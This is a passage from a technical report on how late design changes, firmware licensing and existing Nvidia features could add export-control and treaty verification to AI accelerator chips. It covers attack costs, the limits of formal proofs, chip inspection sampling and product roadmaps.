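| Stopping the matrix units directly | Firmware and a small metal change | The enable signal needs an extra gate under the security processor's control |
| Checking the computation independently | New transistors | Existing control processors are too slow |
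| Detecting tampering or voltage attacks | New transistors, if the chip has no suitable sensor | Firmware cannot measure a quantity that no circuit senses |

Location checks depend on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a reply takes t milliseconds to come back, the chip is at most

100 × t kilometres

from the server. A reply after 5 milliseconds puts it within 500 kilometres. An owner can delay the reply and make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer without moving the chip or its key.

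Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That distance corresponds to a third of a millisecond of round-trip signal time. A small processor may take longer than that to compute a signature, and network routes are rarely straight, so firmware is better suited to identifying the country a chip is in than the building. A dedicated response circuit could reduce the processing time but would need new gates.

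Counting operations is harder because it conflicts with confidential computing. Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that performance counters could let an attacker infer what the GPU is doing, so the chip disables them in full confidential mode, though a development mode leaves them on. A regulator that wanted both privacy and an operation count would need a counter that only the security processor could read.

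A metal change could provide that connection with far fewer spare cells than a whole verification block would need, because the existing processor would do the cryptography. Suppose the counter has 64 bits and is 20 millimetres from the processor, on a die about 28 millimetres across. If each wire needs a buffer every half millimetre, one wire needs 40 buffers, and 64 parallel wires need 2,560. Engineers could instead copy the count into 64 flip-flops and send it along a single wire, one bit at a time. This takes about 170 cells, counting the flip-flops, 64 multiplexers to shift the bits and the wire's 40 buffers.

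If the chip has 0.01 spare cells per square micron and one in ten is a flip-flop, the 64 flip-flops would lie within about 140 microns of the counter. A complete block on the same chip would need cells from a radius of 690 microns. The processor still needs an unused input to receive the wire, and the new cells need a clock, but the change is close in size to an ordinary functional repair. It would also fit more easily into a respin that is already planned.

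New transistors are most clearly needed when a regulator doesn't trust the accelerator to report its own work. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a guarantee processor should be able to repeat the calculations of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip. If the whole chip performs about 2 quadrillion operations a second, one unit performs about 10 trillion. A control processor that completes four operations per clock cycle at 2 GHz performs 8 billion a second, roughly a thousand times fewer, so it could check only small random samples of the unit's work.

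### Licences enforced by firmware

Offline licensing would make a chip stop, or run at reduced capacity, once it has done an authorised amount of work. O'Gara and colleagues suggest it for exports to countries where the risk of theft or resale is high. Petrie designed a version that needs only firmware and some common security features, described in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024). Public documentation suggests that the H100 has the essential features, but does not show how much protected storage remains free.

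Each licence is a small file with the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance in clock cycles, all signed by a regulator. After a secure boot, the chip looks for a stored licence and checks that

- the chip identity in the file matches its own
- the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used
- the allowance is reasonable, for example not negative
- the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.

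If the licence passes, the chip records its serial number and runs for the allowed number of cycles before it needs another. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which at 2 GHz would last just under six days.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because the aim was to turn whole chips on or off, not to control particular workloads. A chip would therefore use up its licence even while idle. The owner would lose any remaining allowance when the power went off, unless the chip had rewritable protected memory.

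The serial number is the hardest part to store, because if an owner can restore an old copy of the memory, the chip will accept a used licence again. Petrie suggests recording each licence in fuses, but estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. With 100 fuses and one fuse per licence, each licence would have to last at least 18 days to cover five years. Longer licences give a regulator less control, because it can't withdraw one that a chip has already accepted.

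A chip without enough fuses could instead request a licence for a new random number each time it boots, as in Petrie's later hardware block.

The update also needs rollback protection, a counter of firmware versions that can only increase. Without it, the owner could reinstall an older version that Nvidia signed before licensing existed. The regulator could use attestation to confirm that the chip's counter has advanced. But one faulty release can undermine the scheme, because a chip whose counter has not advanced past that release can keep running it.

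Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a robust version, and a year until firmware could reach both new chips and those already sold. A more secure hardware version would take two to four years. These are rough figures from 2024. AI coding agents have since made the programming faster, so security testing would probably now take most of the time.

Six months is near the upper end of the 13–28 weeks estimated for a metal-only respin with held wafers, so firmware is not always faster. But firmware work doesn't have to delay a launch, and it can cover older chips.

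Owners would have little reason to install an update that can switch off their hardware. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update by law or make it a condition of easier approval for future purchases, and that manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. New chips could leave the factory with the firmware installed and the version counter set.

### Reusing debug and test circuits

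Chips also contain circuits that let engineers observe internal signals during testing and debugging. These circuits already reach many parts of the chip, so they are attractive for a late addition. *Exploiting Design-for-debug for Flexible SoC Security Architecture* (Basak, Bhunia and Ray, 2016) proposed using them to enforce security policies. Designers normally put a wrapper around each functional block to detect security events, and a central controller decides how to respond. The debug circuits can take over some of the wrappers' work.

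*Theoretical Patchability Quantification for IP-Level Hardware Patching Designs* (2023) describes a central hub that watches transactions through debug circuits and checks them against security rules while the chip runs. It also describes small reprogrammable blocks at the edges of functional units that can override a signal when they detect faulty behaviour. A verification block could use such an override to hold a matrix unit's enable signal at 0 until a licence arrives.

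Most of these designs still need some new hardware. *On enhancing the debug architecture of a system-on-chip* leaves the chip's functional cores unchanged but adds circuits to configure the debug system, store a model of correct software behaviour and alert a trusted program to an attack. Bhunia, Vega and colleagues' University of Florida patent, *Reconfigurable JTAG Architecture for Implementation of Programmable Hardware Security Features* (2024), applies the idea to JTAG, the standard port for testing and debugging chips. It makes the JTAG circuitry reconfigurable, so the chip's designers must include the reconfigurable part before manufacture.

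These proposals fit best as a middle option between a firmware update and a new block. Firmware can use an accelerator's debug signals if they already reach one of its processors. If they reach only an external port, a metal change might redirect a few of them. But debug circuits, like scan chains, could also let an attacker read a customer's data or alter the result. Nertney and Mandakolathur report that Nvidia disables JTAG in confidential mode for this reason. *A secure design-for-test infrastructure for lifetime security of SoCs* therefore proposes securing the test circuits before reusing them to detect attacks.

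### Guarantee processors made from existing parts

The proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go far beyond licensing by letting a chip prove detailed claims about its work, such as the total computation used to train a model, without revealing the model. Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add this capability to an accelerator: build it into the chip or circuit board, attach a separate device, change the firmware, or run software on the host computer.

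They estimate that integrated hardware would take one to four years to reach all leading designs, and that older chips would then take another 2.7–3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years. They had hoped to have a system ready for large-scale use by 2027. Reusing existing processors would be quicker but would give up some security and limit which claims the chip can prove.

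| Component to reuse | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Processors on the AI chip | Direct access to the chip's state | Proprietary design; the chip designer must cooperate |
| Network card | Handles traffic between servers; another company can supply it | Does not observe all work inside a server |
| Server management module | Easy to replace; already measures power | Not on the main data path, so an owner could falsify its readings |
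| High-bandwidth memory | Could read the model's weights directly | Current memory has little or no processing ability |

The network card is the main alternative for a company that has missed tapeout, because it can be replaced without changing the accelerator's masks. Modern cards such as Nvidia's ConnectX-8 have programmable processors and encryption circuits, and can handle 800 gigabits a second. Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a strong candidate because training a large model involves heavy traffic between servers, all of which passes through these cards. Some cards can also read the accelerator's memory, although when Petrie and Aarne wrote their report, Nvidia's confidential mode blocked other companies' devices from doing so.

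They also point out that companies need not design a guarantee processor from scratch, since open-source security processors exist. OpenTitan is an obvious starting point. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) describes another, Caliptra, a reusable root of trust from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. Either could supply boot checks, key storage and signatures, but designers would still have to add the link to the accelerator's data and the programs that evaluate it. This counts as a new block on a chip without such a core, but if the chip already has one, part of the work may need only firmware.

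Control over updates is a central part of these proposals. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the processor accept new firmware only if k of n authorised parties have signed it. For example, a group of five states could require three signatures so that no single state could change the rules. The processor could block the accelerator if the owner failed to install an update every three months or so. Owners could always return to a permanent basic version as a safeguard against ever stricter rules. That version might limit only the size of a cluster.

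An H100 cannot fully adopt this arrangement through firmware. Nvidia could write a program that requires three signatures before it accepts a new set of rules, but the boot code would still accept any later program signed by Nvidia alone, so Nvidia could remove the requirement. To prevent this, the boot code itself would have to check every signature.

### What Nvidia has already deployed

Fleet Intelligence is the largest public example of verification on accelerators that needs no new silicon. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for monitoring power, temperature and faults. Nvidia stressed at the time that the software could read data but could not change a GPU's settings, and that its GPUs had no hardware tracking or kill switches. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported the service's general release on 13 May.

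The service is mostly ordinary software. A program on each server collects data and requests attestation from the GPU. Nvidia runs these checks daily or on demand, and has published the program's source code so customers can see what the program sends. The GPU's hardware supplies the signature, but the surrounding software can change at any time.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which already covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) explains that the tool will verify the identity and location of products for audits by the US export-control agency. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date. Nvidia's chief executive was due to testify to the Senate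 about export controls three days after the announcement, and Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that Nvidia's system estimates location from server data and communication delays. Existing hardware can support this kind of check. In under a year, Nvidia went from offering the service as an option to planning to require it. Changing the chip itself would probably have taken longer.

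Fleet Intelligence is still much weaker than a verification block. It works like a roll call, so a customer that must report 1,000 GPUs but can account for only 900 has to explain the difference. A smuggler who never installs the program sends no reports, and the chips keep working. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Nvidia could not use the service to switch off GPUs found in China. Attestation also covers only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Fleet Intelligence can monitor Hopper chips but does not attest them, even though they have the necessary hardware.

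In 2021, Nvidia also limited cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards partway through a product generation, which shows that a company can add a restriction to newly made chips without waiting for the next design. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler, because the limiter had to distinguish mining from other work. Users eventually defeated the limiter, and a licensing system would have to withstand attackers with more at stake, since an AI accelerator costs far more than a gaming card.

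After the 2022 export rules, Nvidia made the A800 for China, a version of the A100 with its chip-to-chip bandwidth reduced from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. It became public in early November 2022, about ten weeks after the US government first restricted the A100 and one month after the full rules. By the earlier estimate, even a metal-only respin with held wafers would take at least 13 weeks. Unless Nvidia had prepared in advance, the A800 was therefore probably an existing A100 die with some of its links disabled. The H800, a later chip for China, reduced the Hopper generation's bandwidth in a similar way.

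Disabling parts of a finished chip is a fast way to comply with a limit on hardware performance, but it cannot add a meter or a licence check because it only removes existing functions.

### The limits of existing hardware

Like boot code, other firmware can read only the signals wired to its processor, and Nvidia keeps much of this wiring secret. Gu and colleagues scanned the control registers that a host computer can reach on an H100. In confidential mode, 99.78% of them returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values, and Nvidia has not documented what many of them do. Nvidia could choose suitable signals for a meter, but an outside auditor would find it hard to confirm that it had left none out.

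Confidential computing is also designed to stop a different adversary. It protects a customer from the server's operator, and the customer wants the check to succeed. In verification, the customer and the operator may be the same company, and that company may want to hide something. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude sophisticated physical attacks and denial of service from the threats that Nvidia's system must resist. The latter exclusion matters for licensing because an owner can block messages. Even an ordinary company controls the server and the driver, and whether such protections could withstand a state is a separate question.

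Gu and colleagues found a related weakness in the messages between the driver and the GSP. The contents are encrypted, but much of the queue's metadata is not, so an attacker on the host could reorder, repeat or omit commands. Licensing firmware would need to number its own messages and halt if no messages arrived.

The keys and the first boot code are fixed at manufacture. Nvidia therefore cannot repair a flaw in the boot ROM with an update, and an attacker who finds one might be able to run altered firmware on every chip with the same ROM. Someone who extracts one chip's private key can impersonate that chip until Nvidia revokes its certificate.

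Because only Nvidia controls firmware updates, others also have to trust it to keep a verification function in place. A government might manage this risk within its own jurisdiction through contracts and inspections. A rival government would have less reason to rely on those measures and might want boot code that checks for its signature as well as Nvidia's. Nvidia could add that check in a metal-only respin if the chip has a metal-programmed ROM.

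## How late insertion affects trust in the block

A regulator or treaty partner who relies on a verification block needs separate evidence that the added gates do what the RTL describes, that the RTL is secure, and that the chips in use match the design reviewers approved.

| Question | Evidence | Effect of a late change |
|---|---|---|
| Do the gates match the RTL? | Equivalence checking | Small: software repeats the check after each edit |
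| Is the RTL secure? | Adversarial review, proofs of access rules, physical attack tests | Large: reviewers have weeks instead of months |
| Do the chips match the reviewed design? | A record of every edit, and microscope images of sample chips | Large: there are more versions to match |

### What an equivalence check leaves open

Suppose the engineers who add the auth bit store it in a register that the chip's ordinary driver can write to. An owner could then set auth to 1 without a licence. The new RTL and the patched netlist would both contain this flaw, so the equivalence check would pass.

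Mistakes about who may do what are common in security products. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) examines 34 known security bugs in the core firmware of Caliptra, the reusable root of trust for data-centre chips. Fifteen of them involved missing authorisation, weak authentication, faulty signature checks, or a gap between checking a value and using it. These were firmware bugs, but RTL can contain the same kinds of mistake.

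Scan chains leave another gap. Software adds them after synthesis, so they are absent from the RTL, and engineers usually run the equivalence check with scan mode off. The check therefore doesn't cover what someone could do to the auth register in scan mode. Caliptra defends against this risk by erasing its secrets before scan mode begins. The *Caliptra Integration Specification*, published by CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains the code, requires the surrounding chip to send a signal before it enters scan mode so that Caliptra has time to erase them.

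A patch can even lose some of its protection and still pass. Attackers can cause faults by briefly disturbing a chip's voltage or firing a laser at the chip. Designers defend against this by duplicating important checks. OpenTitan's boot code repeats some checks immediately and represents true and false as 0x739 and 0x1d4, which differ in eight bits, so a single flipped bit cannot turn one into the other.

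A second copy of the auth register would serve the same purpose. In normal operation the copies always hold the same value, so software that minimizes the patch may merge them. The merged circuit computes the same function, but a single fault can defeat it. Engineers have to mark the copies so that the software doesn't merge them, and confirm that both are in the final netlist.

Formal methods also leave the physical chip unverified. In *CktFormalizer* (2026), AI agents write circuits in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The proofs cover the source code and the equivalence checks cover the generated RTL, but neither covers changes made after synthesis, cell timing or the electrical effects of the wires.

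### Security checks that need time

Wong and colleagues estimated that design verification takes up to 70% of project effort. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) puts it at 60–70% of development cost and schedule, while Siemens found in 2026 that it took about half of project time. If engineers spend three weeks designing a block and fitting it into the chip, these shares imply another three to seven weeks of testing. The earlier schedule allowed two to eight weeks for the whole patch. Most of this testing checks whether a circuit works, and much of the security work is additional.

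**Adversarial review** means paying experts to look for ways to defeat the design. In August and September 2023, the security firm NCC Group assessed version 0.9 of Caliptra for Microsoft (NCC Group, *Public Report*, 2023). The firm tested the open-source code and consulted the RTL where necessary, although the RTL was not explicitly in scope. A review on this scale could take as long as the longest patch in the schedule, and fixing what the reviewers find would take additional time.

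**Proofs of access rules** can be faster, because software does the searching. For the auth bit, engineers could ask a model checker to prove that at every clock tick t,

auth(t−1) = 0 ∧ auth(t) = 1 ⇒ licence_ok(t−1) = 1,

where licence_ok is 1 only when the block has just matched a valid signature to its current random number. The model checker looks for any sequence of inputs that breaks the rule. It can prove this for the block alone fairly easily, but the proof also has to cover everything else that might change auth, including resets, debug tools and power-saving modes. On a chip that is already finished, most of those circuits belong to other teams, who are busy closing the design.

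**Fault and side-channel tests** have to be run on a manufactured chip. A side channel is an unintended source of information, such as small changes in power use that reveal a private key. Emulation on reconfigurable chips shows how the logic behaves but not how the finished chip leaks information or fails. If a block first appears in a metal-only stepping and fails these tests, another wiring change would add the 9–16 weeks estimated earlier for a repeat with held wafers, plus the time to design the repair.

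The block needs to be tested again after every stepping, because new wiring nearby can change its timing, its leakage and its response to a voltage disturbance, even if nobody has edited the block itself. Only 5% of the custom-chip projects in the Siemens study produced working chips on first silicon, so the block will probably go through these tests more than once. A company in a hurry may retest only the parts it meant to change.

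Petrie's main block stores no secret, so leakage matters much less and the company could focus its physical tests on faults. A block that signs reports with a private key needs physical tests for both leakage and faults.

### The objection to on-chip verification

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, doubt that even a block designed on a normal schedule would be trustworthy. Security features on the AI chip are only one of the six layers of verification they describe. They expect on-chip mechanisms to have irreparable flaws that let owners bypass the mechanisms, unless there is a major effort, which might include replacing millions of chips. They consider complex or changing mechanisms especially vulnerable.

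The main argument for separate monitoring devices is that a chip with a built-in verification block has to both run AI and check it. Improving the chip's security may mean slowing it down, delaying it or changing its suppliers, all of which reduce sales. Separate devices avoid this conflict because their makers can design them for security alone. A flaw in the silicon is also permanent, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

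Some of the evidence comes from 18 interviews with experts. One hardware security expert said researchers had broken every hardware security module (a chip, or part of one, dedicated to security) they could get hold of. Academics said chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products. Another expert called it "very difficult" to persuade companies to give up performance for security.

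Baker and colleagues also point to published failures. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certification. By Intel's count, researchers and companies found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust products in 2024.

This record is good evidence that large, general-purpose products have flaws, but weaker evidence that a single-purpose block of 9,000 gates would. Baker and colleagues also wrote that Nvidia's chips lack a dedicated security module and rely on the GSP, whereas Gu and colleagues found that the H100 has separate processors for boot security and for the device key. Security can also improve. Attacks on the iPhone's secure boot were common in the early 2010s and have since become rare. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing mechanisms may be secure enough, and that a longer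 programme of work could succeed.

Adding the block late makes most concerns about trusting it worse. Outsiders have less time to test its resistance to attack, and by then any security fix must be weighed against delaying the launch.

### A block small enough to prove

One reply is that a very small block can be proved correct, which now takes much less work than it used to. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) reports that one researcher directing AI agents took a small processor from nothing to tapeout in five weeks. The processor has about 11,000 logic cells, roughly comparable in size to Petrie's block. A small, trusted program checked each proof, so no person reviewed them.

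In *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026), AI agents wrote most of the proofs for a far more complicated design. They also found a case where the design's specification allowed behaviour it should have ruled out. After one redesign, people had to read only about 500 lines of definitions.

A proof could therefore fit into a late schedule, but Hickey's project also shows that it would leave much of the design unproven. In the version first submitted for manufacture, only 288 of 902 flip-flops came from designs checked in Lean, and the agents wrote ordinary RTL for the other 614. Hickey had to rely on equivalence checks between the RTL and the netlist. Nobody has tested the processor in silicon, because the chips are not expected until May 2027. Hickey is also a specialist in formal methods, and few chip teams have one to spare near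 tapeout.

A proof covers only the property it states, so a block could be proven to refuse every false licence while the matrix unit has a second enable path that the block doesn't control. Siemens warns that a product can still fail where its parts meet, even if its formal properties pass. In a late change, engineers have to design the block's connection to the accelerator for each chip, so that connection is the part an earlier proof is least likely to cover.

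Caliptra could keep that connection simple. It reserves 64 input wires and 64 output wires for "late binding features", and firmware can read the inputs and set the outputs. If an accelerator already contains Caliptra, engineers could connect one output wire to an AND gate in the matrix unit's enable path, and new firmware could control auth. CHIPS Alliance intends companies to use Caliptra's RTL and firmware without modification, so the reviewed circuit would stay the same and reviewers could spend their time on the new firmware and the connection.

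Earlier review still doesn't guarantee that a reused block is free of security bugs. CHIPS Alliance (2025) lists audits of Caliptra's RTL, boot ROM and firmware among Caliptra's advantages. MacDonald and colleagues have since used AI agents to scan one part of the firmware, and maintainers confirmed 37 findings as new security bugs, though some may be the same bug found in different scans.

### Many blocks instead of one

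Petrie's answer to physical attacks is to put thousands of blocks on each chip. This works if attacks on different blocks are independent, but a flaw in the shared design would let one method defeat every copy.

Let p be the chance that an attacker can physically disable one block without damaging the chip, and q the chance that the attacker finds a flaw common to all n blocks. If the attacker needs to defeat every block, the chance of success is

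q + (1 − q)pⁿ.

The table uses p = 90%, a deliberately skilled attacker. The values of q are also only illustrations.

| Blocks | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 91% | 92% |
| 24 | 9% | 13% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 20% |

A couple of dozen blocks, which a metal-only change might manage, would help a great deal against physical attacks. With about 50 blocks, an attacker's chance of physically disabling all of them falls to about 0.5%. Beyond that number, extra copies add little because the main risk is a flaw shared by every block. A rushed review raises the probability of such a flaw, q. Under these assumptions, 24 well-reviewed blocks (q = 1%) are safer than 1,000 poorly reviewed ones (q = 20%).

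Petrie suggests reducing the shared risk by mixing several designs with different cryptography and by producing different layouts from the same RTL. But each new design needs its own review, and most variants need antifuses or other parts that spare cells cannot provide. A full-mask stepping could include those parts, but a metal-only change would probably have to use one design throughout.

### Smugglers and states

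A flawed block may still be good enough against smugglers. In the 2024 proposal for firmware licensing, Petrie argued that attacks might need costly equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The later hardware design similarly aims to stop unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. Its main adversary is a secret project with about a billion dollars and no state backing.

The attacker's cost per chip is

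F/N + v,

where F is the one-time cost of developing the attack, N is the number of chips and v is the cost of applying it to each one. Take 10,000 smuggled chips worth $30,000 each, or $300 million in total. If a physical attack costs $10,000 per chip, including the chips it ruins, the smuggler spends $100 million on top of the cost of development. If a logical flaw costs $2 million to find and almost nothing to use, the cost is $200 per chip. These costs are assumptions, but they show why a late block meant for smugglers needs a thorough review of its logic more than it needs strong physical protection. Nvidia's mining limiter, which users eventually defeated, is a warning about restrictions that become cheap to remove.

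States are harder to defend against because they can afford expensive attacks on each chip and may not need to hide them. Petrie's more ambitious threat model includes states that take part in the design or manufacture of the chip and may know of secret weaknesses in its cryptography. O'Gara and colleagues call for protection against physical tampering by attackers up to state level. A late change to the chip's wiring can't add a sealed enclosure or a new tamper sensor, although the company could change the packaging or the server separately.

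How strong the block must be also depends on what a government gives up in return. A government can add a weak block to existing export controls at little risk. O'Gara and colleagues think governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing those controls, and a block that has had a few weeks of review is unlikely to provide it.

### Matching chips to the reviewed design

Baker and colleagues outline what a treaty partner would have to do if it trusted neither the company that designed the chip nor the factory that made it. The designer first discloses the relevant RTL, netlist and layout. Experts search the design for back doors and mistakes, and confirm that the three descriptions match. Inspectors then take a random sample of finished chips, strip them layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the images with the layout. Published research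 on unauthorised changes to finished layouts is another reason to check the layout and the chips as well as the source code.

Editing the layout after the review breaks this sequence. The partner could try to regenerate the layout from the new RTL, but Baker and colleagues note that design software can give different results on each run and that a single design may occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Regeneration is even less useful after a change order, because engineers have altered the old layout in place and a fresh run would arrange the gates differently. The company would instead have to give the partner every edit in order, so that the partner could apply them to the reviewed layout and get the same result.

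Baker and colleagues suggest saving inspection time by scanning only a known security module, but building the module from scattered spare cells enlarges the area to scan. At the spare-cell density used earlier, 0.1 per square micron, a metal-only block covers about 250 times the area of a compact one, with the accelerator's own circuits filling the space between the block's gates. Inspectors would have to photograph all of that area, including designs the company wants to keep secret. A reserved gate-array area avoids this problem by keeping the block's gates together.

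Some differences from the public source are also legitimate. A company that uses Caliptra wires in its own secret 256-bit key, ideally just before it hands over the finished design. The CHIPS Alliance specification does not cover the later work of turning the RTL into silicon, so a review of the published code stops well before the masks are made. The company and its partner would have to agree on which differences are permitted and how to inspect them.

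Several steppings multiply the work. If a fraction f of chips differs from the approved design, a random sample of n chips includes at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Inspectors need to destroy 59 chips to have a 95% chance of catching a change that affects 5% of chips. If three steppings are in use, the same assurance for each requires 177 chips, worth about $5.3 million at $30,000 each. Catching a change that affects 1% of chips with the same probability requires 299 per stepping. The sample also has to be random, which is difficult if the owner chooses which chips to hand over.

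The transistor layers of a metal-only stepping should be identical to those of the previous version, so inspectors can reuse their reference images of those layers. They still need to trace the new wiring, since it determines what the transistors do.

The partner must also know each chip's stepping. Attestation reports the firmware, and two chips can run the same firmware when only one has the block. The manufacturer could record the stepping in the certificate for each chip's device key, but the partner would then have to trust or observe how the factory issues the certificates. Otherwise the company could sell chips without the block under certificates meant for chips that have it.

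### What AI tools can recover

AI tools can do some of the security work that a late schedule leaves no time for. In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) surveyed tools for each stage of this work, from listing what needs protection to suggesting repairs. They also ran an automated set of agents on NVDLA, Nvidia's open-source AI accelerator design.

The agents examined the module that receives configuration requests and forwards them to other parts of the accelerator. Each request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for data and two for control. None of these bits identifies the sender or its privileges, and the signal indicating that the module is ready to accept a request is permanently 1. The agents wrote tests for this weakness and simulated 31 requests. The module accepted all of them and forwarded 30 without any privilege check. The remaining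 request went to an unused address.

All 30 results come from one missing check. Hasan and colleagues claim only that the module has no protection of its own, because a larger chip might filter requests before they reach it. If a verification block's auth bit sits behind such a module and nothing upstream filters requests, any program that can reach the module can change the bit.

Some of the suggested repairs could be made much later than others. Making the ready signal depend on an authorisation check could take only a few gates, much like the auth patch. But the module can't distinguish approved senders from others unless requests carry an identity. Adding one means widening the connection and changing every sender, so that work belongs in the RTL before the freeze. The remaining option is to filter requests before they reach the module, which is easier if the chip already has a suitable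 filter.

MacDonald and colleagues have run the best test so far of flaw-finding on roots of trust. Their agents search each source file, debate whether a suspected bug is real and try to demonstrate it in the project's own test system. Maintainers confirmed 64 findings across Caliptra, OpenTitan and a third project, including some in RTL. The tool has also scanned more than 800 proposed code changes in four months, so a company could use it to check each edit in a late change order.

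With Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the tool found only 17 of the 34 known Caliptra bugs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the searching agents found 18, but the reviewing agents wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between scans. Of the 25 issues found across five scans with Flash, 16 turned up only once. Running many scans is an obvious remedy, and it fits a tight schedule because the scans can run at the same time.

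People then have to judge the findings. When more than one Caliptra maintainer labelled the same finding, they agreed only 51% of the time, mainly because one of them gave less weight to missing safeguards that were not exploitable by themselves. A team adding a late block should decide how to rate such findings before the review starts, or disagreements will use up the time it has saved.

The tool simulates RTL one module at a time and does not carry out physical attacks. Multi-die accelerators are even harder to analyze. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) finds that current language-model tools don't account for the connections between dies or the boundaries between suppliers that don't trust each other. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants had moved beyond trials of AI, but only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated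 into their work.

AI tools could shorten code review and proof writing from months to weeks, but the physical tests would still have to wait until the chip has been manufactured. A treaty partner would want to run its own tools on the disclosed design, since it has no reason to accept the company's results. Attackers can use similar tools as long as the chips are in service.

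## Which chip generation could carry the block first

Whether a route is still open depends on how long it takes and when the next chip launches. Published estimates of the time needed to add verification to AI chips range from one month to almost eight years, mainly because they measure different things.

### Published lead times

An informal estimate posted online in 2026, based partly on conversations with semiconductor companies, is more than two years for a change to the die, a few months to add a small processor to the circuit board, and one to two months for firmware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip. They think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

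The table sets these figures beside the estimates by Petrie and by Petrie and Aarne.

| Estimate | Change | Time | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal estimate, 2026 | Firmware | 1–2 months | Engineers finish the change |
| Informal estimate, 2026 | Small processor on the board | A few months | Engineers finish the change |
| Informal estimate, 2026 | Die | More than 2 years | First chips ship |
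| Petrie, 2024 | Firmware licensing | 1 year | Firmware can reach both new chips and those already sold |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Separate secure processor | Less than 2 years | Testing ends and retrofitting can begin |
| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | Hardware built into the chip or board | 1–4 years | All leading designs include it |
| Petrie and Aarne, 2025 | The same | 3.7–7.9 years | Older chips stop being useful for frontier AI |

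The estimates differ mostly because they use different end points. A block could take two years to reach its first chip, another year to reach every leading design, and three more before the chips without it stopped mattering. Estimates of two, three and six years could then all describe the same project.

The estimates also cover different work. The two-year figure for the die assumes that the designers already know what to build, but Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed need years of research first. Petrie's longer firmware estimate is for a new security function that has to withstand attack. One to two months is more realistic for an ordinary update.

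Petrie and Aarne's lower limit of one year looks too short for a new die. It probably fits a change to the circuit board, which their category of integrated hardware includes.

### Accelerator roadmaps in December 2026

Nvidia's current generation pairs Rubin GPUs with Vera processors. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced that the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, had shipped. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company's roadmap was on track.

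The next product, Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027. Nvidia has reportedly dropped a design that put four GPU dies in one package because of manufacturing concerns (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*).

Kyber, the new Rubin Ultra rack that would hold 144 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, may also be late. SemiAnalysis puts the delay at more than 12 months, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) adds that SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, a large circuit board inside the rack, and that Nvidia abandoned a stopgap design after customers objected.

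Nvidia denied the delay (Li, 2026, *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*). A week later, Jensen Huang promised "giant amounts" of Vera Rubin but did not address the rumours about Kyber (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*).

A delay to a server rack does not by itself reopen the design of the chip inside it. Supply-chain sources told Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, that a delay to the Kyber rack was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip roadmap, and Nvidia could sell Rubin Ultra in its existing rack design. But if many customers waited for Kyber, Nvidia would have more time for another stepping before most of the chips shipped.

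Nvidia plans its next generation, Feynman, for 2028. It hasn't disclosed when it will freeze the RTL of Rubin Ultra or Feynman, but Rubin's schedule is a rough guide. Huang told reporters in August 2025 that Nvidia had already taped out the Rubin platform's new chips. Nvidia announced the first shipments about 15 months later, so the gap between tapeout and shipment was probably a little over a year.

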